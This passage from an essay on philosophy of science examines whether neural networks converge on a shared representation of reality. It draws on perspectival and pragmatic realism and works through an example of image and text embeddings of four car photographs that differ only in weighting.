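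A traditional realist can accept the example. It is true for everyone that the tomato and its leaves look different to people with three types of receptor, so the two people's reports are about different relations and don't contradict each other. Two of physicists' models of the atomic nucleus are a harder case, because they conflict if taken literally. One treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid and helps to explain how it splits. The other treats each proton and neutron as moving almost independently in its own orbit and explains why certain numbers of them make a nucleus unusually stable.

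In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi describes models of this kind as tools that scientists from different perspectives can use to explore what is possible and to identify the same phenomena. Realists can reply that each nuclear model is accurate about some features of the nucleus and inaccurate about others, so both can succeed without both being literally correct.

On a perspectival view, networks with similar sensors and training should have similar representations. Networks with different perspectives should agree more about phenomena, such as which nuclei are stable, than about how to represent them. Researchers could test this by asking very different networks the same questions and comparing both their answers and their kernels.

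Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism ties truth and reality to coherent activities that achieve their aims (*Realism for Realistic People*, 2022). In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he recommends keeping several systems of knowledge at once. His example is satellite navigation, which combines Newton's mechanics for the satellites' orbits, quantum physics for their clocks, and Einstein's theories for correcting the time. He also argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too early.

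Chang's view suggests that networks will converge where their tasks require the same successful activities, and that several systems will survive elsewhere. This is close to the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, though Chang insists that the world makes some of our activities fail regardless of what we want. A realist will ask why phlogiston should count as real if later chemists could do more without it. Chang can answer that the later system was better for most purposes but not all. However, this notion of "real" is weaker than the one the convergence argument needs.

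### The same cars in two orders

The four kinds of difference help interpret the disagreement between image models and text models. Suppose there are four photographs, showing a Ford and a Fiat each from the front and from the side. The image model represents each photograph, and the text model its caption, by two numbers, the first for the angle and the second for the make. The image model gives the angle three times as much weight as the make, and the text model does the opposite.

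| Photograph | Image model | Text model | Nearest in image model | Nearest in text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, front | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fiat, front | Ford, side |
| Ford, side | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | Fiat, side | Ford, front |
| Fiat, front | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | Ford, front | Fiat, side |
| Fiat, side | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | Ford, side | Fiat, front |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score with one neighbour is zero, and CKA is only 0.22. Yet dividing the first number in each of the image model's vectors by three and multiplying the second by three gives exactly the text model's vectors. The two models contain the same information and differ only in notation, although the notation affects which cars have the most similar vectors in each model.

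Small changes to the example produce the other kinds of difference. If the captions left out the angle, the text model would describe the same cars in less detail. If they also gave the price, which the photographs don't show, the two models would differ in subject matter too. They would contradict each other if, for example, a caption called the Fiat a Ford, but having different neighbours would not by itself be a contradiction.

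Koepke and colleagues think that scores between image and text models measure translation between two differently organised maps rather than progress towards a common form. Their scores do not show how much the translation would lose. Researchers could test this by fitting a simple function from one model's vectors to the other's and checking, on new photographs, whether details such as the angle survive. If those details survive, much of the fine disagreement between the models is about emphasis, and both could be correct.

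A realist might still say that the make is a better basis for similarity than the angle because it predicts more about the car, such as its engine and spare parts. This is convincing for a mechanic, but a robot that has to avoid being run over needs to know which way the car is facing, and the make is nearly useless for that.

### One model containing every Umwelt

If correct models never contradict each other, one very large model could perhaps contain them all, like the all-inclusive model that Bosch and colleagues consider.

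A combined model could cover different subjects by storing the roads and the geology together. Contradictions would have to be resolved, which might make the combined model more accurate than any of its parts. Different levels of detail are harder to combine. The motions of the molecules determine the temperature of a gas, but no computer could track them all to decide whether to open a window. The model would therefore need to store the temperature separately, along with many other summaries, and it would need some basis for choosing which summaries were worth the space. For a system that has to act, the obvious basis is its purposes.

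Two such models could also contain the same information but weight it differently, like the models of the four cars, or use different parts of it for the same task. A realist who thinks that networks converge on the combined model therefore could not count on a high similarity score.

The score between the combined model and a network trained on what bees see could also be low, even if the combined model contained everything the bee network had learned. The combined model's other information would affect which flowers it placed close together. Model stitching would be a better test because it ignores whatever a task does not require.
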